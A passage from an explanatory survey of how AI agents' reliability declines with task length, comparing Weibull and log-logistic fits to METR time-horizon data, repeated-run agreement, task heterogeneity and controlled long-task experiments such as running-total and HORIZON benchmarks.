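The agent's success rate is 8 percentage points higher than the person's at a quarter of the 50% horizon and 11 points lower at four times the horizon. An employer should therefore give the agent the short jobs and the person the long ones, but one who relied on the 50% horizon alone would consider them interchangeable.

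When the horizons differ, the curves cross somewhere else. Ord read from METR's chart that people succeed about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. An agent with a one-hour horizon and a shape of 0.6 would do worse than people on tasks longer than about half an hour. With a five-hour horizon, it would do better than people on tasks of up to about 35 hours, where both would succeed about 11% of the time. None of METR's tasks in these data are that long, so for a recent agent the human advantage on very long tasks is mostly an extrapolation.

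The human shape is open to question. Ord noticed in 2025 that human success falls more slowly than a constant hazard predicts. A constant hazard that gives 50% success at 1.5 hours would give about 6% at 12 hours, but people were still above 20%. A shape of 0.37 gives 22%, which fits the chart well. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting failed subtasks. But he noted that METR's human curve pools people of different ability, which would flatten it even if each person had a constant hazard.

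People may also give up for reasons unrelated to ability, such as boredom or having something better to do. Suppose their true shape is 0.6, like the agents', but they abandon 15% of attempts at every task length. The resulting curve has an average shape of about 0.43 between one-sixteenth of the horizon and four times the horizon. If they abandon 25% of attempts, the average is about 0.36, slightly below Hamilton's estimate. Giving up could therefore explain the whole difference, provided that people do it about equally often on shorter and longer tasks. They can't have given up that often on tasks lasting seconds, because they rarely failed those, but they could have on the longer tasks, where about half of the attempts failed.

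Running out of paid time has the opposite effect. A blog review of Kwa and colleagues' paper reports that people had an eight-hour limit, so someone who needed ten hours would count as a failure. This lowers human success on the longest tasks and makes the curve steeper. A time limit therefore can't explain the low shape parameter for humans, which might be even lower without the limit.

Task selection could flatten the curve again. METR can time a task only if somebody finishes it, so every task with a measured time has at least one successful attempt. If the human curve is based on such tasks, the success rate can't fall below 25% on any task with four attempts, however long the task is. METR lists accounting for failed human attempts among the reasonable changes it has not yet made to its model.

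Records of why each human attempt ended would help separate these explanations. If someone stopped for reasons unrelated to the task, an analyst could treat the attempt as censored instead of failed. Without such records, the difference between 0.37 and 0.6 is weak evidence that people recover from mistakes better than agents do.

### The Weibull and log-logistic curves compared

Statisticians call METR's formula the log-logistic curve, because it is a logistic curve on a logarithmic time axis. Rearranged to give the success rate directly, it can also serve as a survival model:

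$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

The log-logistic model's hazard falls throughout when $\beta$ is at or below 1, and rises and then falls when $\beta$ is above 1. The log-logistic and Weibull models both have two parameters, so neither has an advantage in flexibility.

Hamilton compared the Weibull and the log-logistic using the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Each did better for seven models. When he fitted all the models together, the log-logistic came out slightly ahead. Ord still slightly favours the Weibull because, apart from the data, he considers its mechanism more plausible.

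METR's March 2026 note tested the curves differently, by leaving out one family of tasks at a time, fitting each type of curve to the rest and predicting the results on the missing family. The Weibull and most versions of the logistic curve did about equally well. A logistic curve with a single slope for all agents predicted best, and Nguyen and Fithian later confirmed that a shared slope predicts better than separate ones. Most of the apparent differences in slope between agents may therefore be noise. That also weakens any conclusion drawn from one model's unusual ratio between its 50% and 80% horizons, including Opus 4.5's.

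The curves agree except where data are sparse. The next table shows how far they diverge for a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of five hours. The Weibull curve uses Ord's typical shape parameter of 0.6. The log-logistic curve uses a $\beta$ of 0.87, based on the average slope for the original tasks in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). With that slope, the odds of success fall by about 45% each time task length doubles.

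| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull | Log-logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 17 hours | 37 hours | 63 hours |
| 50% | 5 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| 80% | 97 minutes | 45 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 90% | 46 minutes | 13 minutes | 24 minutes |
| 99% | 4 minutes | 16 seconds | 89 seconds |

The Weibull's 99% horizon is about one-sixth of the log-logistic's in this example. Ord reports a larger difference in Hamilton's fits, where it is one-twentieth. The factor depends on the slopes, but the Weibull gives the shorter horizon in both cases because it predicts more failures on very short tasks. By comparison, when METR applied a range of reasonable methods to Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2.

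Failures on very short tasks can also distort the rest of the curve. The log-logistic predicts near-certain success on these tasks, so a few failures make the fitted slope shallower. METR demonstrated this by replacing Opus 4.6's results on all tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours.

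One remedy is to assume that an agent sometimes fails even the easiest tasks. METR tried a curve with a ceiling of 99.5%, inspired by research suggesting that people fail at trivial tasks once in every 100 to 200 attempts. With that ceiling, the agent has no 99.9% horizon, because no task is short enough for it to succeed 99.9% of the time.

### Is 50% too low a bar?

In May 2026, after METR published its result for Claude Mythos Preview, Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph based on only 50% success doesn't measure reliable performance. He noted that there are no data at 95% or 99%, and that models still have plenty of room to improve on the existing tasks if the required success rate is 80% or more.

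Marcus is right about the level of reliability. An agent that fails half the time can still be useful if someone can easily check its work and discard the failures. For work that nobody checks, the 50% horizon is a poor guide to usefulness, and the required success rate may lie in the part of the curve where the models' predictions differ most.

METR gives practical reasons for not reporting a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and to time people on. The result would also depend much more on the choice of method and on faulty tasks. If one task in a hundred is broken, even a perfect agent cannot score above 99%.

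METR has reason to be cautious, because confirming a low failure rate takes many tasks. To be 95% confident that an agent's failure rate at a given length is below 1%, an evaluator would need to see it complete about 300 independent tasks of that length without a failure. The Time Horizon 1.1 suite has 228 tasks across all lengths. Running the same task 300 times doesn't help much, because the agent may just be good at that task. Hamilton estimates that telling the two curves apart at failure rates of around 0.01% would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks.

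Adding more short tasks would not fully solve the problem. For the five-hour agent in the table, both two-parameter curves put the 99% horizon below two minutes, and the Weibull puts it at 16 seconds. METR's single-step tasks of that length have little in common with debugging or data conversion, and, as Hamilton points out, success on short tasks may not carry over to long ones. A firm could learn little from a 99% horizon of 16 seconds about which programming jobs it could leave to the agent unsupervised.

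METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as the 50% horizon, because the 50% and 80% trends are so similar. This expectation is reasonable if the curve keeps the same shape across models, as the success of the shared slope suggests. But METR calculates both horizons from the same two-parameter fit, so their agreement is not independent evidence about the 99% horizon.

Even if the 50% and 99% horizons grow at the same rate, agents would reach reliable success at a given task length long after they first reach 50% success. Ord calculated in 2025 that, with a seven-month doubling time and a constant hazard, the 99% horizon reaches any given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. The delay is about four and a half years with the log-logistic curve in the table and about six with the Weibull. With the 89-day doubling time METR estimated for the period since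 2024, the three delays shrink to about 1.5, 1.9 and 2.5 years, respectively. All these figures assume the trend continues.

Even the 80% horizon is sensitive to modelling assumptions. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, describes an analysis by Moss in which the 80% horizon changes by about an order of magnitude once the model allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. The model then has one curve for success on a task of typical difficulty and another for average success over all tasks of that length. Zhao also cites a paper by Mahendrakar whose title states the general problem: every high-reliability forecast depends on which model of failure is right, although the 50% trend barely does.

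METR's November 2026 update, which Kinniment and colleagues published after Hamilton and Ord wrote, contains much longer tasks. The Weibull predicts lower success than the log-logistic on tasks far beyond the 50% horizon, so results on long tasks could favour one of them. These results would not directly determine the 99% horizon, because a curve that fits well for 40-hour tasks may still be wrong for 40-second tasks.

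### Does a long task behave like a short one continued?

All the hazard interpretations above assume that a task that takes a human $t$ minutes behaves like the same failure process run for $t$ minutes. Zhao calls this the prefix assumption. It implies that an agent's success on the first hour of an eight-hour task would be the same as its success on a separate one-hour task. Each METR task has one human time and gives one point on the success curve, so nobody observes success on the first hour alone to make this comparison.

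METR's choice of tasks gives a reason to doubt Ord's model, which multiplies the success probabilities of subtasks. METR wants each task to be a coherent unit that can't easily be split into independent pieces. It would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a 1,000-hour task. Multiplying probabilities works best for separate problems like these. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried. The eighth hour of debugging may be harder than the first because there is more to remember, or easier because the agent has learned how the system works.

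Without the prefix assumption, a shape of 0.6 means only that the risk of failing a task grows more slowly than the task's human time, and this could be due to the tasks METR chose. Nguyen and Fithian found that a 30-minute task is on average only slightly harder for agents than a 2-minute one. Such a small difference in difficulty flattens the success curve and can pull the fitted shape below 1, even if no agent's risk of failing falls as it works.

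The two readings lead to different advice. If the hazard really falls during a task, an agent that has worked successfully for four hours deserves more trust than one that has just started, and supervisors should concentrate on the beginning. If the low shape parameter comes from the choice of tasks, four successful hours may be no evidence that the fifth will go well. METR's success curves can't distinguish these cases, because they never include the same task at two lengths. Distinguishing them requires experiments that lengthen a task while keeping its content comparable, or that record when each run goes wrong.

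## What repeated runs of the same task add

An agent with a 50% success rate on tasks of one length may succeed half the time on every task, or it may always succeed on half of the tasks and never on the others. The success curve is the same in both cases. Running each task twice distinguishes them, because both runs succeed 25% of the time in the first case and 50% in the second.

GPT-5 falls in between, according to METR. Its 50% horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeds half the time on the mixed tasks, two runs of a task in this range would both succeed about 42% of the time.

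This affects how people should use the agent. With METR's thirds, an agent that has succeeded once on a task has an 83% chance of succeeding on it again, compared with 50% if all the tasks were alike. Retrying helps less, because the agent never succeeds on a third of the tasks. Four attempts per task would produce at least one success on only 65% of tasks, compared with 94% if all were alike.

### How often runs of the same task agree

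Nguyen and Fithian found that in 83% of the AI-task pairs in METR's data, every run had the same outcome. If runs were independent and the chance of success depended only on the AI and how long the task takes humans, the figure would be about 60%.

Even 60% is high, because many pairings of model and task have a nearly certain outcome. An early model fails an eight-hour task every time, and a recent one almost never fails a ten-second task. The excess agreement is much larger near an agent's 50% horizon. Six independent runs with a 50% chance of success would all succeed or all fail only about 3% of the time, but GPT-5's runs agreed on roughly two-thirds of the tasks near its horizon.

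A task counts as "always" solved if the agent succeeded in every run that METR made, and METR now makes six runs per task. An agent with a 90% chance of solving a task will succeed in all six runs 53% of the time. Some of the tasks that GPT-5 "always" solved are probably ones it usually solves but sometimes fails.

Some tasks are harder for every AI, which explains only part of the agreement between one AI's runs on the same task. Nguyen and Fithian's second model gives each task its own difficulty, but they still had to add a correlation between those runs. A task may suit one AI and not another of similar overall ability.

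Repeating a task adds less information than testing a new one because runs of the same task agree so often. Suppose an evaluator tests an agent on 100 tasks that divide into METR's thirds. With one run per task, the success rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. Six runs per task would reduce it only to 4.2 points, while single runs of 600 different tasks would reduce it to 2 points. But the evaluator can't measure how often runs agree without repeating tasks. Running 300 tasks twice each would allow that measurement and give the success rate a standard error of 2.6 points.

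Agents look less consistent on other benchmarks. A reliability tracker at Princeton reports a substantial gap between pass@k and pass^k for all models. It also finds that agents choose similar kinds of action from run to run but vary the order, so two successful runs may take different routes. On the retail tasks of $\tau$-bench, GPT-4o succeeded 61% of the time in single runs but succeeded in all eight runs only 25% of the time. People usually cite this drop as evidence of unreliability, but the tasks must also have differed a great deal in difficulty. If every task had a 61% chance of success, eight independent runs would all succeed only 2% of the time.

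METR's tasks vary so much in length that many are far too easy or far too hard for any given agent, which raises agreement between repeated runs. A fair comparison between benchmarks would use tasks at a similar distance from each agent's horizon.

### pass^k at different task lengths

In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) plotted pass^k against human time and called the result a reliability decay curve. They wrote 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, with 99 tasks in each of four classes: up to 5 minutes, 5 to 30 minutes, 30 minutes to 2 hours, and over 2 hours. Ten open-source models attempted each task three times with each of two scaffolds, the programs that give a model its tools and manage its steps. This produced 23,392 completed runs.

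The models' ranking changed by several places between the 5-to-30-minute tasks and the longest ones. The effect of length also depended on the kind of work. On a partial-credit score from 0 to 1, software engineering fell from 0.90 on the shortest tasks to 0.44 on the longest, while document processing fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Khanal and colleagues estimated how long the tasks would take a human themselves and checked a sample against their own completion times. The small drop for document processing may therefore mean that estimated human time is a poor measure of difficulty for that kind of work.

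Khanal and colleagues also found that pass^k differs systematically from the success rate raised to the power $k$. Differences between tasks are enough to produce this gap, even if no run influences another.

Khanal and colleagues also divide the variance in success rates among long tasks by the variance among short ones. This ratio was at least 2.37 for the strongest models and at most 1.26 for the middle group, and they call a high ratio a sign of capability. Simple arithmetic may explain much of this difference. If an agent either always succeeds or always fails at a given task, a strong agent whose average success rate falls from 90% on short tasks to 50% on long ones has a variance that rises from 0.09 to 0.25, a ratio of 2.8. For a weaker agent that falls from 50% to 20%, the variance drops from 0.25 to 0.16, a ratio of 0.64. The strong agent's ratio is higher mainly because its success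 rate on short tasks is near 100%, which leaves little room for variation.

METR's data allow the same kind of analysis on a continuous scale. In *The reliability gap* (October 2026), Merlet Echavarría fitted a curve for the chance that four runs of a task all succeed and found the task length at which that chance is one half. According to Zhao, this horizon is on average 2.33 times shorter than the single-run horizon on METR's original tasks and 2.39 times shorter on Time Horizon 1.1. An agent with a five-hour single-run horizon would therefore have an even chance of succeeding in all four runs on tasks of a little over two hours.

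This ratio would be 1 if the agent always succeeded at some tasks and always failed at the rest. If all tasks of the same length were equally hard, it would be about 6.8 for an agent with the log-logistic slope of 0.87 from the earlier example. The five-hour agent would succeed in about 68% of single runs on tasks a little over two hours long. If those tasks were equally hard, four runs of the same task would all succeed 21% of the time instead of 50%. Merlet Echavarría correctly interprets the ratio as a gap in reliability, but the ratio would be almost three times as large if tasks of the same length did not differ in difficulty.

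### Task differences and the 80% horizon

An agent with an 80% success rate may solve four tasks out of five every time and never solve the fifth. Jonas Moss studied how such differences between tasks affect the 80% horizon in a February 2026 LessWrong post, *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*. He used a statistical model to estimate how much difficulty varies among tasks of the same length. In the model, a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length is as hard for an AI as an average task 4.7 times as long, and at two standard deviations the factor is more than 20.

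Moss calculates the 80% horizon both for a task of typical difficulty and for the average over all tasks of the same length. Suppose an agent's odds of success are 4 to 1 on a typical half-hour task, four times better on an easy one and four times worse on a hard one. Its success rates are 80%, 94% and 50%, which average 75%. The hard task lowers the average more than the easy one raises it, so the average reaches 80% only on shorter tasks. If the typical task has even odds, the three rates are 50%, 80% and 20%, which average 50%, so the two definitions give the same 50% horizon.

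For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Moss puts the 80% horizon at 21.1 minutes for typical tasks and 0.8 minutes for the average over all tasks. METR had reported about 15 minutes. Moss took METR's figure to refer to typical tasks and concluded that METR overstated capability at 80% success by roughly an order of magnitude.

People who work on METR's analysis disagreed with Moss in the comments. METR fits its curve to every run on every task, so the hard tasks at each length already pull the curve down, and its 80% horizon is closer to the average horizon than to the typical one. Moss accepted that he had described METR's method wrongly. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar statistical model that also averages over all tasks, and it gave recent AI models 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The statistician suspected that Moss's spread was too wide because it included tasks for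 which METR had only estimated the human time, so errors in those estimates would look like differences in difficulty.

Moss's order-of-magnitude claim is therefore a weak criticism of METR's calculation. The disagreement does show how much the 80% horizon depends on how one models differences between tasks. Of two statistical models that define the horizon the same way, one gave a higher figure than METR's and the other gave a lower one. Moss himself warned that his intervals were too narrow because he had treated human times as exact.

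### How a mix of tasks imitates a falling hazard

Differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length (heterogeneity) also make the slope of a success curve harder to interpret. Suppose each task has a constant hazard, and at every length half of the tasks are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes, and the other half are easy, with a half-life of 8 hours.

| Task length | Success on hard tasks | Success on easy tasks | Success overall | Easy tasks' share of successes |
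|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 25% | 92% | 58% | 79% |
| 2 hours | 6% | 84% | 45% | 93% |
| 4 hours | 0.4% | 71% | 36% | 99% |

The agent becomes no less likely to fail on a given task as it works, although the overall column makes the hazard appear to fall steeply. Read as a survival curve, that column implies that 42% of runs fail in the first hour, 23% of the remaining runs fail in the second, and about 11% fail in each of the next two. The apparent decline occurs because the hard tasks drop out, and by four hours nearly all the successes are on easy ones.

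Zhao worked out how far this ambiguity extends. In the model, the chance of success on a task with human time $t$ is

$$p = e^{-Z(t/s)^c}$$

Here $Z$ is the task's difficulty, which varies among tasks of the same length, and $s$ sets the time scale. The exponent $c$ is the Weibull shape within a single task, whose hazard falls if $c$ is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. The success curve $S(t)$ is the average of $p$ over $Z$.

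Zhao shows that a log-logistic success curve with slope $\beta$ is compatible with every $c$ from $\beta$ upwards, given a suitable spread of difficulties. The same holds for a Weibull curve with shape $\kappa$. Mixing tasks of different difficulty always flattens the overall curve, so the curves for individual tasks can be steeper than the overall curve but not shallower.

A fitted slope therefore sets only a lower limit on the shape within a task. If $\beta$ is below 1, which means that the 80% horizon is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, a falling, constant or rising hazard fits the curve equally well, and no amount of extra data on single runs would distinguish them. If $\beta$ is above 1, only a rising hazard fits. Zhao simulated tasks with constant hazards and widely varying difficulty, and a Weibull fit to the combined results gave a shape of 0.53, below the 0.6 to 0.9 that Hamilton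 found for leading models. Hamilton's shapes are therefore compatible with the constant half-life that Ord proposed in 2025 and later gave up.

### What a second run adds

A second run of the same task provides the missing information. It faces the same difficulty $Z$, so if the runs are independent, the chance that both succeed is $p^2$, which doubles the exponent in the formula. Making one run longer by a factor of $2^{1/c}$ also doubles the exponent. Averaging over all tasks gives

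$$S_2(t) = S\left(2^{1/c}\,t\right)$$

where $S_2(t)$ is the pass^2 curve, the chance that two runs of a task of length $t$ both succeed. With a constant hazard, two one-hour runs carry the same risk as one two-hour run. The mix of hard and easy tasks shows this. Two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 45% of the time, which is also the success rate for a single run of a two-hour task.

The next table applies the formula to three agents with the same success curve, a log-logistic with a slope of 0.8 and a 50% horizon of one hour.

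| Hazard within a task | Two runs of a one-hour task both succeed | Length at which two runs both succeed half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Falling ($c$ = 0.8) | 33% | 25 minutes |
| Constant ($c$ = 1) | 36% | 30 minutes |
| Rising ($c$ = 2) | 43% | 42 minutes |

Runs of the same task agree most when the hazard rises within each task, because all three agents have the same shallow success curve. With a rising hazard, only large differences between tasks can flatten the overall curve that much, and those differences make runs of the same task agree.

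To estimate the shape, an analyst plots both curves against task length on a doubling scale and measures the horizontal distance between them. The distance is $1/c$ doublings, so it is more than one doubling if the hazard falls and less than one if it rises. Merlet Echavarría's ratios for four runs correspond to 0.61 and 0.63 doublings.

The argument doesn't depend on the exact form of the hazard. Zhao proves that if the average hazard from the start of a task never rises as the task goes on, the two curves are at least one doubling apart at every length. A smaller distance is therefore evidence that the hazard rises at some point in the task, though not necessarily throughout.

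### Zhao's reanalysis of METR's runs

Zhao applied the method to METR's public data on individual runs, using the original tasks and Time Horizon 1.1. He fitted a logistic curve to each model's success rates. He then estimated the chance that two runs of the same task both succeed by counting pairs of runs. An agent with four successes in six runs has 6 successful pairs out of 15, or 40%. Squaring its success rate would give 44%, because squaring slightly overestimates the chance on average. Finally, he found how far the fitted curve has to move along the time axis to match the pair estimates.

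No interval in the main analyses lay entirely above one doubling, so the data provide no support for a falling hazard. These analyses include several hundred combinations of model and method, but they reuse the same runs, so their null results are much weaker evidence than hundreds of independent results would be. Zhao describes the outcome as a failure to detect a falling hazard, which may still exist.

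Zhao defines frontier models as those with a 50% horizon of at least 100 minutes in his own fits. Many of their intervals lay entirely below one doubling, which points to a rising hazard. The table shows how many frontier models had such intervals.

| Data included | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
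| Only tasks on which METR timed people | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

GPT-5 has one of the shortest distances on the original tasks, 0.27 doublings, with a 95% interval from 0.12 to 0.48. Taken literally, this implies a shape of about 3.7, so the hazard would grow more than sixfold with each doubling of the time spent on a task. On Time Horizon 1.1, the distance is 0.46 doublings, so the hazard would roughly double instead.

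The last row of the table weakens the case for a rising hazard the most. On Time Horizon 1.1, the result disappears for all ten models when Zhao leaves out the tasks with estimated human times. Across all the models he could test, frontier or not, the median distance is 0.78 doublings on tasks with measured times and 0.98 on tasks with estimated times. On both kinds together it is 0.66, lower than on either kind alone. The three medians don't cover exactly the same models, but this pattern suggests that combining the two kinds of task creates part of the apparent rise.

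A changing mix of tasks is a plausible explanation. Zhao's formula still holds when two kinds of task are mixed only if their proportions stay the same at every length or agents do equally well on both. The proportions clearly change, because METR had timed people on only five of its 31 longest tasks. Zhao lists the mix of tasks and errors in human time as possible explanations but hasn't established either.

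The original tasks give more consistent results, but those results have two problems. For o3 and GPT-5, the fitted slope is already above 1, so the rise follows from the choice of a log-logistic curve as much as from the repeated runs. Zhao also selects tasks and fits curves differently enough from METR that his estimate of Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon on these tasks is 132 minutes, less than half of METR's 289.

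### What the rising hazard assumes

The calculation assumes that runs of the same task are independent. Runs that METR launches together may share a broken server or a faulty tool, which would make them agree for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. With Zhao's method, this agreement would look like a rising hazard. He therefore repeated the analysis with pairs of runs from different batches, separated by gaps of at least an hour. He also compared agreement within and between batches and found no clear difference, but this test is weak. In simulations with a true extra correlation of 0.1, it detected the correlation at most 13% of the time.

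METR's reruns must also be unrelated to the outcomes. METR says it often has to restart runs because its infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. If restarts are more common on hard, long tasks, the distance between the curves changes. In two of Zhao's examples, tasks with a constant hazard appear to be 1.14 and 1.73 doublings apart instead of 1, which would make the hazard seem to fall. Random error in the human times also tends to widen this distance, so it would more often hide a rising hazard than make one appear.

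Difficulty must have the same distribution at every task length, which the public data can't confirm. Zhao made no correction for testing many models in many ways, and his estimates rely on the success curve being log-logistic.

Zhao, the paper's only author, discloses that AI assistants, mainly Claude, did much of the mathematical derivation, wrote and checked the code, and drafted the text. He says he checked the proofs and results himself. The use of AI matters little for the central formula, which anyone can verify in a few lines of algebra, and other parts of the theory follow from established results about mixtures. The reanalysis deserves more caution because it depends on many decisions about which tasks and runs to include, though others can test those decisions because the code is public.

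Even if all of these assumptions hold, a shape parameter above 1 describes the hazard within a task only if a long task behaves like a short one continued (the prefix assumption). Otherwise, it means only that the risk of failing a task grows faster than the time a human needs to complete it, perhaps because longer tasks are harder from the first minute.

METR's runs therefore don't show whether an agent deserves more or less trust after hours of successful work. To find out, Zhao suggests running the same task repeatedly at several lengths, with each version forming the start of the next longer one, and deliberately inserting errors to see whether the agent recovers.

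## Experiments that vary task length on purpose

METR's eight-hour tasks differ from its one-minute tasks in much more than length. Researchers can instead build tasks that repeat or extend the same kind of work, which leaves fewer possible causes when success falls. They then sort results by designed length rather than by the time humans take. Sinha and colleagues control differences other than length most tightly, because every step in their experiment is the same operation. The control is looser in HORIZON, a benchmark that joins or extends short tasks, and loosest in the benchmark by Khanal and colleagues, which has different tasks at every length.

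### A running total over many turns

Sinha and colleagues wanted to know whether models fail at long tasks because they can't plan them or because they make mistakes carrying out the plan, so they supplied the plan. The model first receives a dictionary that assigns an integer between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn, it receives one word, looks up the number, adds it to a running total and reports the new total.

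The experiment has two measures of accuracy. Task accuracy is the share of runs without a mistake so far, so plotting it by turn gives a survival curve. Turn accuracy is the share of runs in which the latest update is right, even if the total was already wrong. Suppose the true total is 40, the model has reported 50, and the next number is 7. An answer of 57 counts as a correct turn, but the run still counts as failed for task accuracy.

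Sinha and colleagues tested seven models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, 100 runs each, and told them to answer without written reasoning. Five of the seven were nearly perfect on the first turn. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a constant 99% accuracy per turn, 86% of its runs would have had no mistakes by then. Larger models stayed accurate for much longer than smaller ones that did equally well on the first turn, a difference that a one-turn test would not have shown.

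But the first turn is easier than the rest, because the total starts at zero and the model only has to look up a number. When Sinha and colleagues tested look-ups and additions separately, models were nearly perfect at both over many turns. Accuracy fell slowly when models were given the numbers and had to keep a running total, and faster when they also had to look the numbers up. Part of the early drop therefore comes from combining two operations rather than from length.

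### Self-conditioning

Turn accuracy also fell as runs went on. This could be because the conversation was getting longer or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with prepared ones, varied the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. The turn and format stayed the same, so only the errors in the history differed.

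The original models were still less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, even with an error-free history. Sinha and colleagues attribute this to the longer text. The totals also grow, typically into the hundreds by turn 100, which makes the additions harder. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. They use the term self-conditioning for this effect, in which past errors make new ones more likely. It possibly occurs because language models learn to continue a text in the way it began, so a history of wrong totals becomes an example to follow.

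They then tried several remedies.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Models with more than 200 billion parameters | Nearly perfect at turn 100 with an error-free history, but past errors still lowered accuracy |
| Asking the model to reason step by step | Past errors still lowered accuracy |
| Asking the model to recheck its earlier total | Early gains for Gemma3 models, which then ran out of room for text sooner; almost no gain for Qwen3 |
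| Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering | Past errors had no visible effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong |
| Showing the model only its most recent turns | Higher accuracy for Gemma3 12B |

The last remedy works here because the model needs only the latest total. It would be risky in a task where an instruction from the first turn still matters at the end. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations for the reasoning models' results, but their experiment doesn't separate them. Training that rewards correct answers may weaken the tendency to continue the pattern, or it may help that the software deletes the model's earlier working from the conversation.

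Self-conditioning can't cause a model's first mistake, because until then its history contains no mistakes. It therefore can't explain why Qwen3-32B failed within 15 turns, and it has no effect on task accuracy at any length. Suppose two models each have a 2% chance of making a mistake per turn until their first one. After that, one stays at 2% and the other rises to 20%. Both complete 50 turns without a mistake in 36% of runs, although the second model makes far more mistakes in the other runs. Self-conditioning matters for work in which an agent can recover from a mistake or earn partial credit, because it makes further mistakes more likely after the first.

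For more realistic tasks, the evidence is mostly indirect. Sinha and colleagues read notes on failed runs from three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% of failures on GAIA, 48% on ALFWorld and 33% on WebShop resembled self-conditioning. They concede that judging which steps in such runs are correct is subjective. The notes also cover only failures, and agents may repeat mistakes in runs that succeed.

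Peng and colleagues describe two later studies with better controls. In a 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, models playing repeated social-dilemma games cooperated more when the researchers replaced the visible history with cooperative records of the same length. This also separates content from length, but in a very different task. ChainSWE, a benchmark of 304 software bugs arranged in 100 chains, varies the code an agent inherits. Average accuracy per bug was 58.9% when each bug began from correct code and 36.5% when agents had to build on their own earlier changes. Of 663 failures on later bugs in a chain, 318 were on bugs the same systems had solved from correct code. Some of these failures would have happened anyway, since an agent can solve a bug in one run and fail it in another, so the 22-point fall in average accuracy is better evidence.

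### How many steps fit in one answer

Sinha and colleagues also lengthened the task by giving the model many words at once and asking for a single total. They searched for the longest list each model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, no model they tested got beyond six words. With it, GPT-5 reached 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. The models date from 2025, and each score comes from 20 to 50 runs.

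If every addition had the same chance of error, GPT-5's limit would correspond to one error in about 9,800 steps and Claude's to one in about 1,900. On lists of ten words they would score 99.9% and 99.5%, so a short test would show almost no difference between them.

A model could in theory learn to add a whole list in parallel, which would make the list's length irrelevant. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, which are harder to do in parallel. Written reasoning again made a large difference, and without it models couldn't multiply even two matrices.

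The number of steps doesn't fully determine difficulty, even in a task this simple. When Sinha and colleagues split the same number of additions into turns of different sizes, Qwen3-32B did worse with many simple turns, while Gemma3 12B did worst with medium-sized turns. They consider success at such tasks necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work, where an agent has many possible actions and more than one correct plan.

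### Longer web, database and robot tasks

In April 2026, Wang and colleagues released HORIZON, which lengthens tasks that are closer to real work. They started with tasks that models could solve. For operating-system and database tasks, they inserted steps that no solution could skip, such as a permission check or another filter. For web and robot tasks, they joined several separate tasks into one. They tested GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet on more than 700 tasks. Success collapsed after very few extensions on web tasks but held up for longer on operating-system and database tasks.

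The robot tasks take place in a simulator with two arms and three coloured cubes. The model receives the cubes' positions and writes one complete plan using four types of action: return to the starting position, move a gripper, grasp and release. The simulator carries out the plan, and a person judges the result. The table gives the mean success rate over three runs, plus or minus one standard deviation.

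| Length | GPT-5-mini | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 0.926 ± 0.064 | 0.963 ± 0.064 |
| Second | 0.407 ± 0.170 | 0.259 ± 0.064 |
| Third | 0.259 ± 0.231 | 0.111 ± 0.111 |
| Longest | 0.074 ± 0.064 | 0.037 ± 0.064 |

All eight means are multiples of 1/27, which is consistent with three runs of nine tasks. GPT-5-mini would then have succeeded 25, 11, 7 and 2 times out of 27, and Claude 26, 7, 3 and 1 times. The decline is much too large to be chance. The apparent change in which model leads could be chance, because Claude is ahead by only one success at the shortest length and GPT-5-mini by only four at the next. The standard deviations show only how much results varied between runs, not how either model would do on other tasks.

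Compounding explains little of the decline. If each task at the second length joins two of the shortest tasks, compounding alone would lower GPT-5-mini's success rate to 86%, but the observed rate was 41%. A drop to 41% would require joining about 12 of the shortest tasks. That estimate is rough because the 92.6% success rate on the shortest tasks is uncertain, but even a true rate of 76% would require joining more than three.

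The joined tasks probably interfere with one another. A plan that moves a second cube must avoid knocking over the first, and Wang and colleagues allow for extra coordination steps of this kind. The model writes its whole plan before anything moves, so a history of failed actions can't have caused the result, and the result can't show how well a model recovers from a dropped cube.

Wang and colleagues also had a language model sort failed runs into seven types, such as planning errors and forgotten constraints. On 40 runs, its labels agreed with one person's at 0.84, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Two human experts agreed with each other at only 0.61, so the higher figure may partly depend on which person was chosen. Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures dominate as tasks get longer. But their overall breakdown pools all task lengths within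 each domain, so it shows which failures are common but not whether they become more common with length.

### Different tasks in each length class

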